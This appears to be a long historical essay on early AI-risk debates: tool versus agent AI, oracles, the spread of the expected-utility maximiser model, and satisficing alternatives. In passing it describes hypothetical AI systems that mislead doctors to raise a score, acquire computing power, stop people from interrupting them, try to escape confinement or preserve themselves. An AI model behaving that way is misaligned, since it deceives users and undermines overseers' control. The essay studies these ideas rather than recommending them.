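Of what Karnofsky had found, a passage by Yudkowsky about an AI that only answers questions came closest to an answer. Yudkowsky had written that such an AI would still need goals to decide how to think, since it would have to choose what to learn and pick a good answer from an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague. Google Maps also picks good answers from many possible ones without doing anything else.

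Yudkowsky published a full reply later in 2012. He accepted that a tool might be the best design, but denied that it was obviously the best or would make his institute's work unnecessary. He argued that anyone who built a powerful tool would need people who could look at its mathematics and see what it would really do. He also listed prominent AI researchers and science-fiction writers who had thought about the dangers and not proposed tools.

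Yudkowsky then questioned whether the calculation in Karnofsky's first step was as simple as it sounded. Google Maps uses shortcuts to find a good route without checking every one, and for harder problems the choice of shortcuts has a large effect on the answer. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. They studied the structure of the puzzle and invented new algorithms. To improve on such work, a tool would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much more than scoring a list of options.

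The second step could be just as hard. If a chess program recommends a move and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, its users may be unable to check how the protein will fold. A tool therefore has to choose what to tell people, and somebody has to define what counts as a good explanation. A reader gave Yudkowsky an example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the AI tells him he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

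Karnofsky responded by asking how people might turn even Hutter's AIXI into a tool. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs and may represent the world in ways unrelated to ours, so its users could not simply ask it what a plan would do to people. Karnofsky thought this sounded difficult in the abstract, but pointed out that programmers often build displays that make unfamiliar calculations understandable. Yudkowsky mentioned that the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar competition to predict film ratings combined 107 algorithms. Karnofsky guessed that its designers had good ways to see why it made its recommendations, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had evidence about how the designers had worked.

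Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software consists of tools. Computers reallocate memory and cars correct skids without anyone's permission, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them. He thought people overlook this software because they mostly notice the programs they interact with, and that designers leave people out whenever asking them isn't worth the trouble. This was his best argument about what people would build, and it requires no assumption about utility functions.

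### Whether searching for plans brings the maximiser back

Karnofsky's tool does maximise, since its first step looks for the action with the highest score. Whether this makes it dangerous depends on what it scores. Suppose a medical system can recommend treatment A, which would cure 100 patients if doctors used it, or treatment B, which would cure 60. Doctors are 30% likely to follow a recommendation of A and 90% likely to follow one of B. If the system scores each treatment by how many patients it would cure if doctors used it, it recommends A. If it scores each recommendation by the expected number of cures that would follow, A gets 30 and B gets 54, so it recommends B. It could do even better by exaggerating B's benefits until every doctor used it, raising the score to 60.

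Only the second system, which chooses its reports by how people will react, has a reason to mislead them. The suicidal patient was a victim of such a system. Karnofsky had described the first kind, and Yudkowsky's example shows how it might turn into the second if designers asked it to search for the most effective explanation. A fixed format avoids this problem for a road map, where users need only the route, the distance and the time, but it would be much less useful for a plan with a million steps.

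Even a tool of the first kind could find dangerous plans. If it scored traffic plans by speed alone, it might recommend driving over pedestrians, like the badly designed traffic controller in Yudkowsky's 2001 example. A person would notice this and reject the plan. But if the plan were too complicated to understand and people followed it anyway, they would be performing the step that the programmers had left out, which was to carry out the plan. Karnofsky himself described tools as dangerous, though much safer than agents.

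Bostrom discussed oracles and tools at length in *Superintelligence*. He thought an oracle could be useful even if people didn't trust it, as long as they asked questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For instance, it may take years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but multiplying them to check the answer takes almost no time. Questions whose answers can't be checked this way, like the one about the protein, would still be a problem, and people would probably want to ask many of them.

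He was more doubtful about tools because he worried that a powerful search could find solutions its designers never imagined. He gave an example from research that used a process like natural selection to design circuits. The researchers wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but left out a component that seemed indispensable. The process produced a circuit that worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. Nobody would call this process an agent, and its result was harmless. A much more powerful search for ways to cure a disease could produce an equally unexpected plan with far worse effects.

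A sophisticated program might also act while it is still searching. It might plan how to carry out the search, and Bostrom suggested that such a plan could include getting more computing power or stopping people from interrupting the work. The search would then no longer be a calculation that happens safely before anyone acts. This could happen only if the program can consider actions outside the search and has a way to carry them out. A route planner that can only compare roads on a stored map meets neither condition, but a program that writes and runs its own code may meet both.

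Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent on purpose than to let one emerge by accident from a powerful search. If designers kept an agent's values separate from its beliefs, they would know where to look for the criteria it would use to judge every plan. This is a reason for designers to build an explicit maximiser, not a prediction that AIs will become maximisers. It applies only if designers can build an agent with separate values. A trained neural network does not store its values in a separate, labelled part, so making it an agent on purpose would not show designers where to inspect them.

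Others sympathetic to the institute's concerns saw promise in some limited designs. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey written partly at MIRI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) listed oracles among the most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, they preferred AIs that learn human values or have human-like designs.

Today's language models support part of what each side expected. Karnofsky was right that very capable software could answer questions and leave its users to decide what to do. But developers have turned the same models into agents by letting them run programs and carry out many steps without approval, largely because, as Yudkowsky argued, asking a person is often too slow or expensive.

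## How the model spread through a small community and why it stayed

Yudkowsky had been describing advanced AI as roughly an agent with a utility function for about a decade when Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the Singularity Institute had not argued for this model. Many of the people who accepted the model knew one another. Conference pages and acknowledgements record some of their contacts, but we mostly have to infer from their writing why they kept the model.

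### Where the writers met

Yudkowsky started SL4, the mailing list where he argued about goal systems with Goertzel, Loosemore and Hibbard. His institute later helped fund Goertzel's work. The institute's staff therefore knew people who wanted to build AI without a utility function, and had heard their reasons.

Omohundro spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in September 2007. *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009), a page of talks and interviews on his website, lists some of his appearances after that. The institute interviewed him that October. In March 2008 he attended AGI-08 in Memphis, a conference of about 130 scientists who wanted to build general-purpose AI. Later that month he addressed the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded in 1998, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a biographical chapter. In November he sat on a panel with Goertzel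 and Peter Norvig, the co-author of the standard AI textbook.

The textbook's next edition discussed Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's warnings in 2009, but the fact that the panel took place doesn't show that it led to this discussion. People who attended the same events did not necessarily agree. In Memphis, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis asked whether work on general AI should go ahead at full speed even if it would probably cause human extinction. Omohundro was shocked to see half the audience raise their hands.

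The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford was connected to the same circle. It backed Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published his 2008 posts on the Allais paradox. Those posts later moved to LessWrong. In December 2012 the institute sponsored a conference on the impacts and risks of general AI, where Omohundro gave a keynote about his chess robot, according to his website, Self-Aware Systems.

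The acknowledgements of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* show how informal these contacts could be. Armstrong thanked Bostrom, Daniel Dewey, Owain Evans and the philosopher Toby Ord, along with BruceyB, the LessWrong reader who invented the game show with the paperclip prizes. Critics and defenders of the model also read each other's work closely. Muehlhauser, for example, read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism of the institute before Karnofsky published it.

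### What the citations passed on

Bostrom took the word "supergoal" from Yudkowsky's 2001 book and used it in his 2003 paper on paperclips. Shulman brought Omohundro's drives to the institute by writing about them in 2010. He had earlier suggested to Omohundro one of the exceptions to the rule that an AI protects its goals. Bostrom reworked the drives in 2012. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the institute the same year, took their description of an AI with a utility function from Dewey, who had adapted it from Hutter.

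The model lost some of its qualifications as it spread. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro made his prediction depend on how many resources an AI would need to remove its irrationalities. Salamon cited his paper from the same year for the claim that optimising for an outcome was a stable end point, without discussing that condition. She needed a premise for a talk on another subject, so this was a reasonable shortcut. But a listener who hadn't read Omohundro could easily have thought that he had settled the question.

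Later accounts simplify the history further. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of discussions on LessWrong, names Yudkowsky (2001), Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as theoretical foundations of the field, but only Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs would become expected-utility maximisers. Yudkowsky was mostly advising designers, and Bostrom was describing which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Citing all three for Omohundro's prediction makes it look better supported than it was.

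People in the circle also criticised its claims. Armstrong and Sotala were both sympathetic to concerns about AI, and with Ó hÉigeartaigh they wrote one of the most careful criticisms of Omohundro's prediction.

### Studies of the community

The writers had few outside reviewers. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a journalistic article in Transformer, describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and gave up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, published a long article on superhuman AI in 2010. A LessWrong summary, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, remarked that authors in the field would be pleased to have a peer-reviewed article to cite.

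Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace this community to the early 2000s and examine its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn that close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation could lead everyone to think alike.

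This could explain how an assumption spreads without anyone checking it. However, the study describes a community that had grown much larger and richer by the 2020s, and doesn't test whether expected utility spread this way between 2001 and 2014. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* has the same limitation. It analyses 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. Few of the early safety writers published at such conferences.

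Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for unstated assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They chose peer-reviewed work because they expected it to be more rigorous, and cited Sotala and Yampolskiy's observation that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate. This makes their review a poor guide to how the early writers came to share the model, since much of that happened on mailing lists and blogs.

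An argument in the comments under the 2011 summary of Chalmers's article is a small piece of evidence from the time. A commenter who had spent a year at the Singularity Institute (SIAI) suggested that well-designed AIs might all converge on a morality people would approve of. Readers gave him the standard reply that an AI has no reason to care what its makers valued. He complained that they were answering a familiar mistake that resembled his view, and that he obviously knew "basic SIAI arguments". Another reader compared him to an engineer who proposes a perpetual motion machine and points to his degree when someone mentions the conservation of energy.

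The comparison was fair, because he had given his conclusion with little argument. But the exchange also shows that people took an unusual idea seriously only after it had been worked out in detail, while a familiar one could be stated in a sentence. This put Loosemore at a particular disadvantage, because he kept most of his design secret.

### A model people could calculate with

Omohundro recommended the rational agent model partly because it could be studied mathematically. In the abstract for a 2011 talk at Monash University, he wrote that the behaviour of fully rational minds is "precisely defined and amenable to mathematical analysis", but that such minds need too much computation to run on the computers of the time.

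Economists had less to offer anyone who wanted to drop completeness. Robert Aumann had published a utility theory without that axiom in 1962. It gives preferred options higher numbers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. For the agent that can't rank its wedding album against a Fabergé egg, we could assign 10 to the egg, 11 to the egg with a dollar, and either 5 or 20 to the album. Both assignments respect the agent's preference for the extra dollar, so we can't use the numbers to predict whether it will take the album. The standard theory is much more useful to a theorist who wants to predict a choice.

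In a 2022 LessWrong discussion about why people focused on expected-utility maximisers, one participant blamed the overemphasis mainly on a lack of good formal models of weaker goal-directed systems. Another thought that a maximiser was probably close to stable when it examined and modified itself. A theorist could then choose a utility function and predict what the AI would do even after it had rewritten itself many times, which is hard for an agent whose way of making decisions might change.

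Other agents were sometimes easier to analyse mathematically than the maximiser. In their 2013 work on self-modifying AI, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used a satisficing agent because it made their proofs simpler. Taylor's proofs about quantilizers two years later also show that researchers could study a non-maximising agent rigorously. Mathematical convenience therefore explains why people started with the maximiser better than it explains why they took so long to formalise alternatives.

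Texts that contain no proofs, such as Bostrom's 2003 paper, more likely used the model because an AI with one simple goal makes a vivid example than because the model is useful in proofs. A participant in the 2022 discussion admitted that he fell back on paperclips when explaining the risk quickly to the public. He thought it would be better to give examples of AIs with a thousand goals, if people considered those more realistic. But nobody has a description of such an AI as short as "an AI that makes paperclips".

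### The maximiser as a limiting case

One participant in the 2022 discussion defended the focus on maximisers, saying that people study them to see how systems would behave in the limit of very strong optimisation. He thought this was sensible as long as they remembered that they were looking at a limit.

Muehlhauser and Helm's genie example is a good way to find gaps in a proposed set of principles, whether or not anyone ever builds such a machine. Omohundro's 2007 argument is different because he was predicting what self-improving systems would become.

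A maximiser isn't the worst case for every safety measure. In Salamon's example, a modest reward is enough to keep a confined maximiser from trying to escape if it has little chance of succeeding. But a system that training has repeatedly rewarded for getting past obstacles might try every lock it comes across without comparing the gains, and the reward wouldn't stop it. Designers who prepared only for a maximiser might rely on the reward and neglect the locks.

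Another participant objected that no physical system could reach this limit. Standard expected-utility theory, like AIXI, treats an agent's thinking as having no effects of its own, such as using energy or producing heat, and puts the agent's hardware outside the world it cares about. Omohundro's warnings are largely about an AI that edits its own code and acquires more hardware, both of which the standard theory leaves out.

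### Lessons in clear thinking

LessWrong taught its readers expected utility theory as part of teaching them to reason better. In 2008, Yudkowsky used the Allais paradox to persuade people that their own choices were mistaken, and in 2019 he used similar lessons about coherence to explain what to expect from machines. Readers who had accepted the theory as a standard for themselves may have found it natural to assume that a smarter machine would meet it more fully.

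Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, came closest to giving this explanation in the 2022 discussion. He found it ironic that the community that had taken utility theory so seriously had also developed updateless decision theory, which he believed showed utility theory to be wrong. He thought that taking utility so seriously had probably led the community to the discovery. In his view, utility theory was so simple, and looked so obviously correct, that people built on it everywhere without tracking which ideas depended on it.

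Yudkowsky wrote about an AI's utility function in 2004, nearly four years before his Allais posts, so he can't have got the idea from those lessons. They don't explain Omohundro's use of the model either, since he took it from economics and thought it described people badly. Bostrom even denied that an agent has a strong general reason to make its beliefs consistent. The lessons are more likely to have affected how readers received the model than how these writers arrived at it.

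### Nothing to observe

Drexler argued that people extrapolated from ideas about human thinking because early AI was too rudimentary to learn much from. Goertzel had similarly argued on SL4 in 2002 that the real study of goal systems would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Without such systems, a theory of what an ideal agent would do was one of the few things anyone could reason from.

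Humans were the one kind of general intelligence that people could observe. Loosemore pointed out that seven billion people manage without a utility function or a stack of goals, and Armstrong and his colleagues also tested Omohundro's thesis against the human case. Defenders of the model replied that engineers could design tidier minds than evolution had. Yudkowsky planned to design an AI's motives by hand, but many AI researchers were already training neural networks. Good had suggested in 1965 that people would train the first ultraintelligent machine.

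The lack of examples also can't explain why the expected-utility model survived once language models arrived. The 2022 discussion was started partly in response to a recent post by someone at MIRI about an AI whose only aim was to fill the universe with granite spheres. By then anyone could try a capable AI system that nobody had given such an aim. People who kept using the expected-utility model either thought later systems would be different or no longer depended on it for their conclusions.

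### The 2022 discussion

The person who started the discussion took the second view. They thought arguments based on expected-utility maximisers were mostly disconnected from reality, and suspected that dwelling on them might even be harmful, since people who noticed the bad argument would trust the conclusion less. They still considered AI an existential threat. Their reasons were that many kinds of goal-directed system would find power useful, that economic competition would favour systems that seek power, and that people might gradually lose out to AI without any single system taking over.

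Several people who replied thought the disagreement was smaller than it looked. One said that most supposed arguments from expected utility require only an AI that has goals and is fairly good at achieving them. Another began to write that he sometimes used "EU maximisation" as shorthand for weaker ideas like this, but he searched his own posts and found no examples. He guessed that he had been silently improving other people's arguments as he read them. If many readers did the same, a flawed argument could circulate for years among people who would have rejected it if they had taken it literally.

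Garrabrant's objection was more radical, because he thought utility theory was a mistake even as an account of ideal agents. A standard example in this literature involves a fair coin. If it lands tails, someone asks the agent for $50. If it lands heads, the agent receives $1 million, but only if it would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

$$0.5 \times (-50) + 0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = \$499{,}975$$

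on average, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, however, paying just loses $50. An agent that now considers only the world it is in will refuse, and so will miss out on the million whenever the coin lands heads. An updateless agent pays, because it still cares how its plan would have worked out in the other case.

One participant argued that paying breaks the independence axiom. The agent prefers keeping $50 to losing it, but reverses that preference when each option is half of a gamble whose other half is the heads case. But the other half differs between the two gambles, because the million depends on whether the agent pays. If we treat each complete plan as a single option, the updateless agent in this example picks the plan with the highest expected payoff. Garrabrant claimed that no good argument shows a rational agent must have a utility function,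 though he didn't deny that it could have one. He objected that the arguments all assume an agent stops caring about the possibilities its observations have ruled out.

His criticism applies to the model as a standard of rationality and much less to its use in prediction. Someone asked whether he expected trained systems to be updateless and suggested that this ideal might be just as far from real systems as expected-utility maximisation. That seems likely, at least for systems not trained on problems of this kind.

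Another participant was more worried about how people changed their minds. In his experience, someone might accept that an idea was unsuitable, such as modelling an AI as a search through every possible plan, but keep the beliefs they had based on it. For instance, a person might stop predicting that AIs will become exact maximisers but still expect them to want unlimited resources, although that expectation depends heavily on the AI acting on every small gain.

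This is also why we only partly agree that the case for AI risk never needed the model. Self-preservation and some resource gathering follow from weaker assumptions about an agent that plans ahead, but the more extreme forecasts, such as an AI using whole galaxies to recount its paperclips, do not.

### Whether other designs were neglected

By 2014 the community had produced some work on limited or non-maximising designs, but little of it was technical. This work included the 2012 study of question-answering AI, Armstrong's post on satisficers, Karnofsky's case for tools and Bostrom's discussion of all three in *Superintelligence*. In February 2012 Armstrong also asked LessWrong for help with the mathematics of "reduced impact", or making an AI change the world as little as possible. Another LessWrong commenter had written an essay in 2009 on superintelligences that stop once they meet a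 set criterion. Loosemore and Goertzel had their own designs, outside the institute's research.

Satisficing was never popular on LessWrong, and few of Armstrong's readers had proposed it when he argued against it in 2011. He wrote that a satisficing agent has a lot to recommend it in theory, and a reader answered that he had never come across this idea on the site.

Ten years after *Superintelligence*, SatisfIA, a research group led by Jobst Heitzig, made the clearest complaint that alternatives were being neglected. Its *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) said that too few researchers were working on AI without an objective function. The group doubted that people could agree on a safe utility function, write it in a form a computer could use, or check that an AI was following it. Its own agents have "aspirations", which are constraints on what should happen, and don't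 maximise anything.

Suppose a robot has to deliver an average of 10 parcels a day and can choose between a quiet route that averages 8 and a motorway route that averages 20. A maximiser always takes the motorway. An agent with an aspiration of exactly 10 can take it one day in six and the quiet route on the others:

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 20 = 10$$

The agent meets its target but sometimes still uses the more extreme option, so SatisfIA adds separate safety criteria, such as how much an action would change the world. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) applies the approach to several measures at once, such as parcels and fuel, without combining them into a single score.

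SatisfIA had a practical interest in calling the subject neglected. On its project page, the group describes its focus on non-maximising agents as its original contribution and says it is looking for funding. But its account of its own size supports the claim of neglect. In spring 2024 the project consisted of about a dozen people who each gave it a few hours a week.

Researchers also had reasonable grounds for spending little time on such designs. Armstrong and others had argued that a satisficer might build a maximiser, and SatisfIA concedes in a footnote that its agents might cause others to maximise, a problem it leaves for later. Its researchers also assume that engineers must write the agent's decision rule by hand, which excludes systems that consist of a single trained network, as most of today's leading systems largely do. And a participant in the 2022 discussion warned that new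 approaches often look promising only because they are still too vague for anyone to see how they would fail.

Armstrong's 2011 objection about satisficers turning into maximisers was weaker than it had seemed. His *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, published in 2017, describes an agent that wants its expected utility to stay within a certain range. It has no immediate wish to become a maximiser, because a maximiser might overshoot the range. Armstrong called the agent "somewhat odd", partly because it may prefer not to learn things that would push its expectations outside the range. The community might have looked for such an agent sooner if it had found satisficers more interesting, but it would still have had to show that the agent was safe and useful.
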